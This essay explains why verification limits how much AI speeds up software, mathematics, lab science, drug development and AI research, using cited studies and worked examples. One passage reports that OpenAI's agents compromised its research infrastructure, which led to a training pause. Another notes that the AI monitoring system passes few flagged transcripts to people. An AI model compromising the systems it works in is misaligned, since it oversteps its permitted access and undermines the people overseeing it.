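The filter can also show experts where to look for mistakes. Nie and colleagues ran it with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints that claimed to solve important mathematical problems, and it found mistakes in all of them. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions held after revision. Confirming a flagged mistake takes much less work than searching a long paper for it.

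### AI reviewers for code

OSVerify leaves the final verdict to an expert. AI code reviewers can take over more of the checking, as they did at the software company where the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. They are fast and cheap, so if they also review well, the third premise is wrong for much of software.

The 2026 studies find gains in speed but little sign of better checking. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* examines 1.02 million pull requests in 207 GitHub projects. In many of these projects, reviews led to faster decisions when AI agents took part, especially if an agent began the review or several agents contributed. Review quality did not improve along with speed.

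In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests that had received comments but no formal approval or rejection. Projects merged 68.4% of those reviewed only by people and 45.2% of those reviewed only by agents. The difference doesn't show that the agents reviewed badly, because a reviewer who catches more faults will also see fewer changes merged, and maintainers may leave the least promising changes to agents.

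Chowdhury and colleagues examined 98 abandoned pull requests that only agents had reviewed. In 60% of them, at most three in ten comments were useful, meaning that they addressed matters such as crashes, security or poor design. The researchers identified useful comments partly by keywords, so they may have missed some. They also cite a larger analysis in which developers acted on 60% of comments from people but 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from agents, depending on the agent. If one comment in ten is useful and each takes three minutes to consider, a developer spends half an hour for every useful comment, even if the AI reviewer is free to run.

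Faster review may also attract more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who began using Copilot Reviewer, an AI reviewer that GitHub introduced in February 2025, with others who had not. The adopters reviewed about 10% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with 14% more comments on each. If a tool saves a tenth of the time per review and submissions rise by a tenth, total review time falls by only 1%.

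Most of the lasting increase came from automated accounts. Submissions from people rose sharply in the first month and later fell below those in the comparison group, while submissions from bots kept growing. Most of these bots were simple rule-based programs, such as those that do routine maintenance, rather than AI agents. At any given moment, a person's change was 4.2% more likely to merge if Copilot had reviewed it, while a bot's change was 21.5% less likely. The gain in speed was smaller for larger changes. Maintainers chose whether to adopt the tool, so some may have adopted it because they already expected more work.

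### Errors that the generator and the checker share

An AI reviewer may miss the same faults as the AI system that wrote the code, particularly if both are based on the same model. Suppose that 50 of 100 faulty changes contain faults of a kind that neither system can recognise. If the reviewer catches 80% of the others, it finds 40 and leaves 60. A second pass by the same reviewer would find at most eight more, and no number of passes could find more than 50 in all. A person who catches only 40% of faults, but misses them for unrelated reasons, would find 24 of the remaining 60, at least three times as many as the second AI pass.

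Such overlap is likely to be common. Chowdhury and colleagues note that review agents often check code written by an agent from the same company. DeBardeleben warns that agreement among several models can't establish that an idea is sound if the models share training data and ways of failing. Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify found a mistake in a draft number theory proof that human readers and 12 rounds of review by two leading AI systems had missed. OSVerify is also built from AI models, so changing how a model searches can reveal faults that repeating the same review does not.

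Overlap has to be measured in each case, because it can't be inferred from agreement between the two systems. An organisation can have people carefully check a random sample of what the AI reviewer passed, or track which faults users later report. Planting known faults takes less work, but those faults may be easier to spot than the ones the generator makes.

### Formal proof checking

The problem of shared errors almost disappears when the checker is a small program that follows fixed rules, such as Lean. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and the result of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. This raises m in Gan's formula to nearly one for the steps of a proof.

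People still have to check that the formal theorem means what they intended, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the theorem as written. Suppose a theorem begins "let n be an even prime number greater than 2". No such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about it. That contradiction is obvious, but in research mathematics the conflicting conditions may be buried in several long definitions. Lean's conventions can also mislead people. For example, it defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula that involves subtraction may not mean what a reader expects. An AI system that keeps searching until Lean accepts something could find such loopholes by accident.

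Checking a theorem's statement is usually much less work than checking its proof, because a theorem that takes half a page to state may have a 100-page proof. The statement is easiest to check when it is about simple objects such as networks and whole numbers. In newer areas of mathematics, someone may first have to write formal definitions of everything the theorem mentions, and a mistake in one definition affects every result that relies on it. But once experts have agreed on a definition, later theorems can reuse it without another check.

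The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 show how much reviewing time this could save. DeBardeleben reports that they form 372 families of related results, and that by OpenAI's account an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro work. Suppose a referee needs 40 hours to check one family's main proof by hand, but only two hours to check that a Lean statement expresses the intended result. Checking all 372 main proofs by hand would take 14,880 hours, or about nine years for one full-time referee. If they all had Lean versions, it would take 744 hours.

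Many, but not all, of the proofs have Lean versions. If half of the families had them, the total would be 7,812 hours, and referees would spend 95% of that time on the half without them. Most of the remaining gain would therefore come from formalising more proofs. Nie and colleagues note that this still takes a lot of resources for research mathematics. If AI systems learn to do it with few resources, referees will spend most of their time on the statements.

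Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but not whether the result is new or worth knowing. Mathematicians still have to read the results they want to build on, so a collection of correct theorems can grow faster than anyone's understanding of it. Whether this is a bottleneck depends on what the theorems are for. An engineer who needs one inequality can use it as soon as Lean has verified the proof, but a mathematician who hopes to learn a new method has to study the argument.

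### Robotic laboratories

Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean, but machines can do some of the physical work of testing. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) describes several self-driving laboratories. One, SAMPLE, chooses protein designs, assembles the genes, produces the proteins, tests them, and uses the results to choose the next designs. Another, Clio, mixes electrolytes, measures their physical properties, and adjusts the recipe.

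These systems save the most time when handling samples is the slow part. Suppose an experiment needs two hours of handling and then 46 hours for cells to grow. A technician who works 40 hours a week can handle 20 experiments a week, while a robot that works at the same speed around the clock can handle 84. The robot greatly increases throughput, but each result still takes 48 hours. If every round depends on the previous one, the laboratory can complete at most three and a half rounds a week with either, and fewer than four even if handling were instant.

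Waiting is probably a much smaller part of the work for Clio's measurements, so automation can shorten each round as well as increase the number of tests. But an electrolyte that does well on those measurements may still fail in a battery meant to last for years, and finding out requires charging and discharging the battery many times. Robots can set up thousands of these tests at once, but they can't speed up the batteries' normal aging.

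Standard procedures can greatly increase the volume of testing. Ding cites a project that produced about 776,000 measurements of how stably proteins fold, all under the same conditions. These measurements are real physical evidence, but a protein drug has to do more than fold stably. Laboratories can most easily automate tests that are small, fast and repeatable, and these are often the tests least like the final use. How well they predict results in that use therefore matters as much as their speed.

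Automated laboratories can also improve the candidates by recording their failures. Ding describes a case in which researchers trained a model on old records of chemical reactions, including failed ones. The conditions it recommended worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those that human experts chose. That is about 14% more successes from the same number of tests. But he warns that a laboratory that relies only on data from its own equipment can compound that equipment's biases. A second laboratory may need to repeat the important results.

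DeBardeleben expects closed-loop laboratories to help most where the samples, procedures and instruments are standard, and less in work that depends on unique observations, field campaigns or large facilities. A particle accelerator has limited beam time, so a robot that prepares samples faster only lengthens the queue. Safety reviews can also delay the start of an experiment. In research on patients, growing seasons and supernovae, better use of the available observations is likely to help more than faster handling.

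### A model of work that nobody can afford to check

If these remedies are not enough, organisations may use the work anyway. Catalini and colleagues model this choice across the whole economy. Each task in their model has two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power

cost to verify = wage × time until the outcome is clear ÷ experience of the checker

A firm automates a task if automating it costs less than the wage of a person who could do it. It can afford to verify the result if verification costs less than its budget for checking. Verification costs more when mistakes take longer to come to light, because the person who signs off on the work remains responsible in the meantime. Tasks fall into four kinds, depending on whether they meet each of the two conditions.

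| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Machines do the work and people check it | Firms are tempted to use unchecked work |
| **Expensive to automate** | People do the work and others can check it | People do the work and others have to trust them |

Suppose that firms can afford to verify 40% of all tasks, regardless of how hard each task is to automate. If machines can do 30% of all tasks, the automated tasks that firms can verify make up 12% of all tasks, and those they can't verify make up 18%. If computing power doubles and machines can do 60% of all tasks, the unverifiable part doubles to 36% of all tasks but remains three-fifths of the automated work. For that fraction to grow, the tasks that machines reach later must be harder to verify, or checking must get more expensive.

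In the model, checking gets more expensive because people lose practice. Their experience settles at

experience = (hours of routine work + hours of simulated practice) ÷ rate at which skills fade

If automation halves the routine work and nobody adds simulated practice, experience eventually halves and the cost of every check doubles. Experts' corrections also provide training data that helps machines take over more tasks.

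Catalini and colleagues prove from these formulas that, with enough computing power, machines can do every task, but the share that firms can verify never exceeds what human checkers can cover. They also prove that this share falls with less practice and rises with more simulated practice, quicker feedback or a larger budget for checking.

The contrast between the two costs, however, is an assumption, because computing power appears in the formula for automating but not in the one for verifying. The path of computing power, the wage, the budget for checking and the idea that automation reduces human practice are also assumptions. When a machine learns to do a check, such as running a software test, the model counts that check as ordinary automated work. Human verification is then whatever machines can't yet check, which makes it scarce almost by definition.

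In the model, firms can also use AI for checking, at a cost that falls as computing power grows. This would close the gap if the model did not add a large penalty for errors that the AI worker and the AI checker share. The penalty is plausible, but Catalini and colleagues assume its size and do not measure it. If it were small, cheap AI checking would solve most of the problem. Their assumptions seem to fit unusual, long-running work better than mathematics with formal proofs, where computing power has made checking cheaper too. The model is therefore useful for describing what happens if checking falls behind, but it doesn't show that this will happen.

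### Who pays for the errors

A firm in this position compares the cost of a check with the losses it expects to bear itself. Skipping the check saves the firm money when

cost of check > chance of a fault × chance that the check catches it × extra cost to the firm of finding it later

Suppose a review costs a firm $100, one change in ten is faulty and the review catches 60% of faults. If a missed fault costs $500 to repair, the review prevents an average loss of $30, so the firm should skip it. If the fault exposes customers' data and does $50,000 of damage, the review prevents an average loss of $3,000 and is well worth doing. But if the customers bear 99% of that damage, the review saves the firm only $30, and the firm will skip it.

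Catalini and colleagues call the harm that falls on others a "Trojan Horse" externality, because unchecked work can look like good work until something goes wrong. They would use liability rules or insurance to make firms pay for more of that harm, which in this example gives the firm a reason to pay for the review. In Murray's MIT Sloan article *Seeing real value from AI*, Catalini compares the accumulating risk to technical debt, the future work that programmers create when they take shortcuts.

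Skipping reviews looks better than it is when faults take a long time to appear. Suppose a software team has 100 hours a week for reviews and repairs, a review takes one hour and catches every fault, and AI writes as many changes as the team wants, a tenth of them faulty. If the team reviews every change, it releases 100 a week. If it reviews only half, it releases 200 a week, ten of them faulty. If users take six months to discover the faults, the team spends those months with doubled output and no visible problems.

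What happens next depends on how long a repair takes. The table shows how many changes a week the team can release in the long run if it keeps reviewing half of them.

| Hours to repair a fault found later | First six months | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 154 |
| 10 | 200 | 100 |
| 12 | 200 | 91 |
| 30 | 200 | 50 |

If repairs take three hours, skipping half of the reviews is still a good decision. If they take 12 hours, the faults from the first six months need 120 hours of repairs a week when they surface, which is more than the team has. In the long run, the team then releases fewer changes than if it had reviewed everything. The break-even point is a ten-hour repair, because fixing the one fault in ten changes then takes as long as reviewing all ten. A manager who looked only at the first six months would see the same figure in every row.

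### When skipping a check is reasonable

Skipping the check makes sense when errors do little harm and are easy to see and reverse. A shop that tries AI-written product descriptions can see within days which ones confuse customers and replace them in a minute. A software team can release a change to 1% of users, watch for crashes and withdraw it if there are any. The users then do the validation, but few of them are exposed and the team gets the result quickly.

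Skipping checks is harder to justify when errors can go unnoticed, can't be undone, spread to other work, or strike many places at once. A subtle security flaw may cause no trouble until someone exploits it, so a long period without complaints is weak evidence that the software is secure. A drug can do harm that stopping the treatment doesn't undo. An error in widely used software or a published dataset is easy to correct at the source, but other people may already have built on it. If 1,000 firms use the same AI system and it makes the same mistake at all of them at the same time, the average loss per firm is a very poor guide to the damage on the worst day.

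An organisation can check a random sample instead of every item. If it checks 500 of 10,000 items and finds five faulty ones, the true rate is probably between 0.3% and 2.3%, or 30 to 230 faulty items. That may be accurate enough to decide whether product descriptions need more review, but not when a fault could cause serious harm. Even if the sample contains no faults, the other 9,500 items could include more than 50 faulty ones. If any one of those could kill someone, the organisation has to check all 9,500 or not use them.

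## Forecasting AI-accelerated work

Anyone forecasting how much AI will speed up a field has to judge which checks people will do faster, which they will drop and which nobody can shorten. A single estimate for the whole field hides these judgements. Forecasting each stage of the work separately makes them easier to get right, and makes it easier to see later which one was wrong.

### Building the forecast

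1. List the stages from the first idea to the finished result.
2. For each stage, write down its capacity, how long an item spends there and the share of items that pass.
3. Mark the fixed-duration steps.
4. Decide how AI will change each figure, and when.
5. Calculate throughput and latency separately.
6. Find the stage that will be the bottleneck after the change.
7. Write down, in advance, the observations that would show the forecast to be wrong.

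Items fail along the way, so the capacities need a common unit. Room for 100 trial starts is worth much less than room for 100 regulatory reviews if only one drug in ten gets as far as review. The simplest unit is finished items:

finished items per year = the smallest value, across all stages, of (capacity × share of items entering the stage that eventually finish)

For latency, add up the times at successive stages, including waits.

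The fourth step takes the most judgement. A measured change at the same stage is better evidence than a general impression of how capable AI has become. Forecasters should also allow for the possibility that people will change the rules, as the software company did when it stopped requiring human review of every pull request.

### A drug forecast

In this illustrative example, companies take five years to get a drug ready for human trials, the trials take seven, and regulatory review takes one, so a successful drug takes 13 years. The fixed part of each stage is the time spent on steps that have a set duration.

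| Stage | Capacity per year | Time | Fixed part | Share that pass | Approvals it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and laboratory tests | 120 drugs ready for trials | 5 years | 0.5 years | (counted afterwards) | 12 |
| Human trials | 100 starts | 7 years | 4 years | 10% | 10 |
| Regulatory review | 30 applications | 1 year | none | 100% | 30 |

Trials are the bottleneck and allow ten approvals a year. Companies could get 120 drugs ready each year, but they prepare only 100 because trials have no room for the other 20.

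Suppose AI cuts the five years of early work to one and lets companies prepare ten times as many drugs, but they still start only 100 trials a year. Each drug arrives sooner, but approvals don't rise. Doubling the success rate in trials would instead double approvals without making each drug arrive sooner.

| Change | Approvals per year | Years per drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 13 |
| Faster design and more candidates | 10 | 9 |
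| Trial success doubles to 20% | 20 | 13 |
| Both | 20 | 9 |
| Both, and twice as many trial starts | 30 | 9, plus a growing wait for review |

In the last row, 200 trial starts a year produce 40 successful drugs, but regulators can review only 30 of them. Review becomes the next bottleneck, and its backlog grows by ten drugs a year. A forecaster who multiplied the improvements together would have predicted 40 approvals a year.

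The nine-year figure holds only if drugs don't wait for a place in a trial, and during the changeover they may have to. Suppose companies keep starting 100 design projects a year, and trials have room for 100 drugs a year. For four years, the last of the old five-year projects finish alongside the first of the new one-year projects, so 200 drugs a year become ready and a backlog of 400 builds up. After that, 100 drugs a year become ready again, but the backlog remains. If companies test drugs in order, each new one waits four years, and the total is 1 + 4 + 8 = 13 years, the same as before design sped up. To get down to nine, companies have to abandon 400 drugs, test new ones ahead of the backlog, or pause design work for a while. Abandoning the weakest 400 would probably be best, since it would also raise the success rate.

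The fixed steps add up to a lower limit of 4.5 years. Anyone who predicts less has to explain which of them will disappear.

A forecaster who is unsure of the inputs can use a range for each and calculate a range for the result. If trial starts rise from 100 a year by between 0% and 50%, and the success rate is between 10% and 20%, there will be between 10 and 30 approvals a year, as long as companies can prepare the extra drugs. Faster design would not change that range, so a forecaster interested only in approvals does not need to forecast design speed precisely.

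### When the effect would appear

Suppose AI helps companies choose better drugs, and the first of these enter trials at the start of 2028. If trials and review take eight years, the first extra approvals come in 2036. Until then, regulators are deciding on drugs that companies chose without this help. If regulators now approve ten drugs a year, someone who expects AI to double approvals and someone who expects it to change nothing would both predict ten in 2032. Ten approvals that year would therefore not be evidence for either view, and a rise to 15 would need some other explanation.

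Intermediate results are much more useful. If part of the improvement is a rise in Phase II success from 40% to 60%, 50 Phase II trials would be enough to identify the correct rate about nine times in ten. Counting approvals for a year after 2036 could distinguish 10 a year from 20 about equally well, but the Phase II results would arrive several years earlier. Phase II results still wouldn't show whether the drugs succeed in Phase III.

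Reductions in latency also take years to confirm. If drug development time falls from 13 years to nine, the first drug to benefit will still take nine years to finish. Companies can report much sooner that early work took one year, but that figure covers only the first stage.

### Observations that would show the forecast wrong

Suppose someone forecasts that checking will limit a field's output after AI arrives. Four measurements would help to test this.

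| Measurement | What the forecast implies | What a different result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | Grows, or stays large if candidates stop arriving faster | Checking has sped up, or people skip it |
| Age of waiting items | Rises along with the backlog | The limit is at another stage |
| Pass rate | Stays about the same | Candidates have changed, or the standard has |
| Share checked | Stays about the same | People have changed what they require |

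The age of waiting items matters because records of completed reviews leave out everything still in the queue. If 50 items arrive each week and the reviewer checks only the ten easiest, on the day they arrive, the average recorded review time is less than a day. The other 40 items join the queue each week and may never be reviewed.

No single measurement is enough. For example, a rising pass rate could mean that AI produces better candidates or that tired reviewers approve more of them. An organisation can tell these explanations apart by having someone re-examine a random sample of old and new candidates without knowing which are which.

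Numbers also make a forecast easier to test. "Reviews will become a problem" is almost impossible to refute, but "by next June at least 200 items will be waiting for review, and people will still check at least 80% of them" could easily prove wrong.

### The stages of AI research

In AI research, a candidate is often a proposed change to how developers train a model. Someone has to write the code, train smaller models to see whether the idea works, interpret the results and decide whether to include the change in the next large model. Checking relies mostly on experiments, computing and human evaluation. AI companies have published much more about how often they use AI at these stages than about how much faster the whole process has become.

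Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that as of August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction. It worked fully autonomously in none of the areas measured. These figures are self-reported, and Claude helped produce them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate the level of automation.

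Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, nevertheless reported no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings are compatible. If the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of the time and now took none, the other 74% would limit the speedup to about 1.35 times (1/0.74). To double the pace, the company would also have to do the remaining work almost 1.5 times as fast. Claude may be helping with that work too, but the index measures how much AI takes part, not how much time it saves.

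Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Checks on the agents' behaviour also rely heavily on machines. Raj reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and that about 50 of these reach a person.

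OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains the most detailed figures from inside a company, all self-reported. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the available computing had also grown. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. High-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output.

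The length of the interventions matters more than their frequency. If a six-hour task needs 15 minutes of a researcher's attention, one researcher can oversee 32 such tasks in an eight-hour day. If it needs two hours, the researcher can oversee only four, or three workdays of agent effort. Because the researcher's day is then full, agents could become much faster without finishing more tasks.

Computing looks like another constraint. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers could hardly have found uses for that much computing within a week unless they had other experiments waiting. OpenAI expects computing to become more important as other bottlenecks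 shrink, and it doesn't expect overall progress to rise as fast as its figures on code and experiments.

People also decide whether the work should continue. OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and then for two weeks it paused one type of training on the latest models it intended to deploy. A forecast based only on researchers and computing power would have missed that delay. Forecasts should therefore list safety evaluation as a separate stage with its own capacity.

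### What happens when agents do a whole project

Company figures mostly describe individual tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested entire projects, without relying on the developers' assessments. The research questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper.

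The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with very little technical help. But the authors rejected the agents' two papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with reasonable ideas, many of them similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after small, badly designed tests. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both used less than half of their budget for running the model, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

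The agents also had plenty of feedback. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human experts, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents needed to start again, but they mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviews might look accurate only because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well, so we can't tell from the experiment whether AI could take over this check.

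Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that they were reading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. A second agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one question, which makes it less likely that the problem was specific to one model. But much of the research at AI companies may consist of improving a known measurement, which agents already do well, and the result provides little evidence about that kind of work.

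Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 of their collaborators for predictions beforehand. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Most correctly expected the papers to fail for lack of creativity and judgement. Asking for separate predictions about each stage showed which part of the forecast had failed.

### Whether faster research speeds itself up

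A new drug doesn't help companies run the next trial, but a better AI model can help researchers build its successor. Forecasts of AI research therefore need to include a feedback loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would be strong enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or the amount of computing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In a simplified form, it requires

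return to research × research gain from better AI × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

The first factor compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research inputs. An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computation to train an equally capable model. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and inputs have both been tripling each year, which makes the first factor 1. They estimate the third factor at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The second factor then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

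They compare this with a rough estimate of what has happened so far. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. To reach it, staff would have had to become almost 12 times as productive.

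Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would come to only about 4% per point. METR, which evaluates AI systems, also notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews an earlier Anthropic risk report.

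The threshold could also be lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With the same growth in research inputs, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and an actual gain of 9% would exceed it. But research inputs may also have grown faster recently, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. The calculation is more useful for deciding what companies should measure than for determining whether a self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

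Even a strong loop can run into a bottleneck. Suppose training relies on two algorithms that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times as efficient would make training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and no further improvement to it could make training more than twice as efficient as it was at the start. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with changes that take few resources to verify, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while and then slow down, in which case a forecast extrapolated from the early acceleration would be much too high.

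### Where forecasters disagree

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He expected progress to become about ten times faster rather than 100 times, partly because experiments and trials take time. But he argued that trials are slow in large part because they have to evaluate drugs that barely work, and that very effective treatments can get through much sooner, as the Covid vaccines did.

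In the illustrative pipeline, approvals could increase tenfold if 30% of drugs succeeded in trials, companies started about 330 trials a year, and regulators could review 100 applications a year. But the first extra approvals would still come eight years after those trials began, when most of a ten-year period had passed. Laboratory discoveries could come sooner, and Amodei's forecast covered more than approved drugs. For patients to benefit on his timescale, though, trials would have to get shorter as well as more successful.

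Very effective drugs would help with that, because doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter. If the three years of each drug's trials that aren't fixed shrank in proportion, they would take nine months, and the whole path would fall from nine years to 6.75. Optimists and sceptics differ most over the remaining four years of treatment and follow-up. Covid infections were common enough for vaccinated and unvaccinated groups to diverge within months, but many chronic diseases change too slowly for that. Agrawal and colleagues expect clinical trials to hold back the gains from AI, possibly for a long time, which in effect predicts that most of these four years will remain. Amodei's forecast depends on much of that time disappearing, through larger effects, earlier measurements or regulators who accept shorter trials.

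Forecasts of AI research can seem further apart than they are because they concern different events. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor autonomously. They also cite a 2025 study that asked whether the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave that a 20% chance and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) 8%. A system could build its successor without speeding up progress if the work still had to wait for experiments. Progress could also speed up substantially before full automation, a possibility METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking.

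The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but much less understanding of how far this will accelerate AI capabilities. People disagree mainly about the testing stage, when researchers find out whether an idea works. Those who expect a large acceleration think AI will choose experiments so well that researchers learn much more from each unit of computing, or that it will get reliable answers from smaller experiments. Those who expect less think large experiments and human judgement will remain necessary.

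The evidence on AI judgement is mixed. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues made poor decisions throughout a six-day project. It may be easier to make a single good decision than to notice, days later, that the whole approach has failed.

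Clearer evidence may not arrive in time to settle these forecasts. In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks existing evidence is insufficient for forecasting automated AI research, and that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It recommends collecting better indicators than the current ones, which depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

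Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies look for the bottleneck by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing for experiments, and with both. If managers expected 10% more progress from doubling the researchers and 60% more from doubling the computing, AI systems that only supply more research labour would add little until companies had more computing or needed less of it for each experiment. The answers would be opinions, but a company could test them by randomly assigning extra researchers to some teams and extra computing to others.
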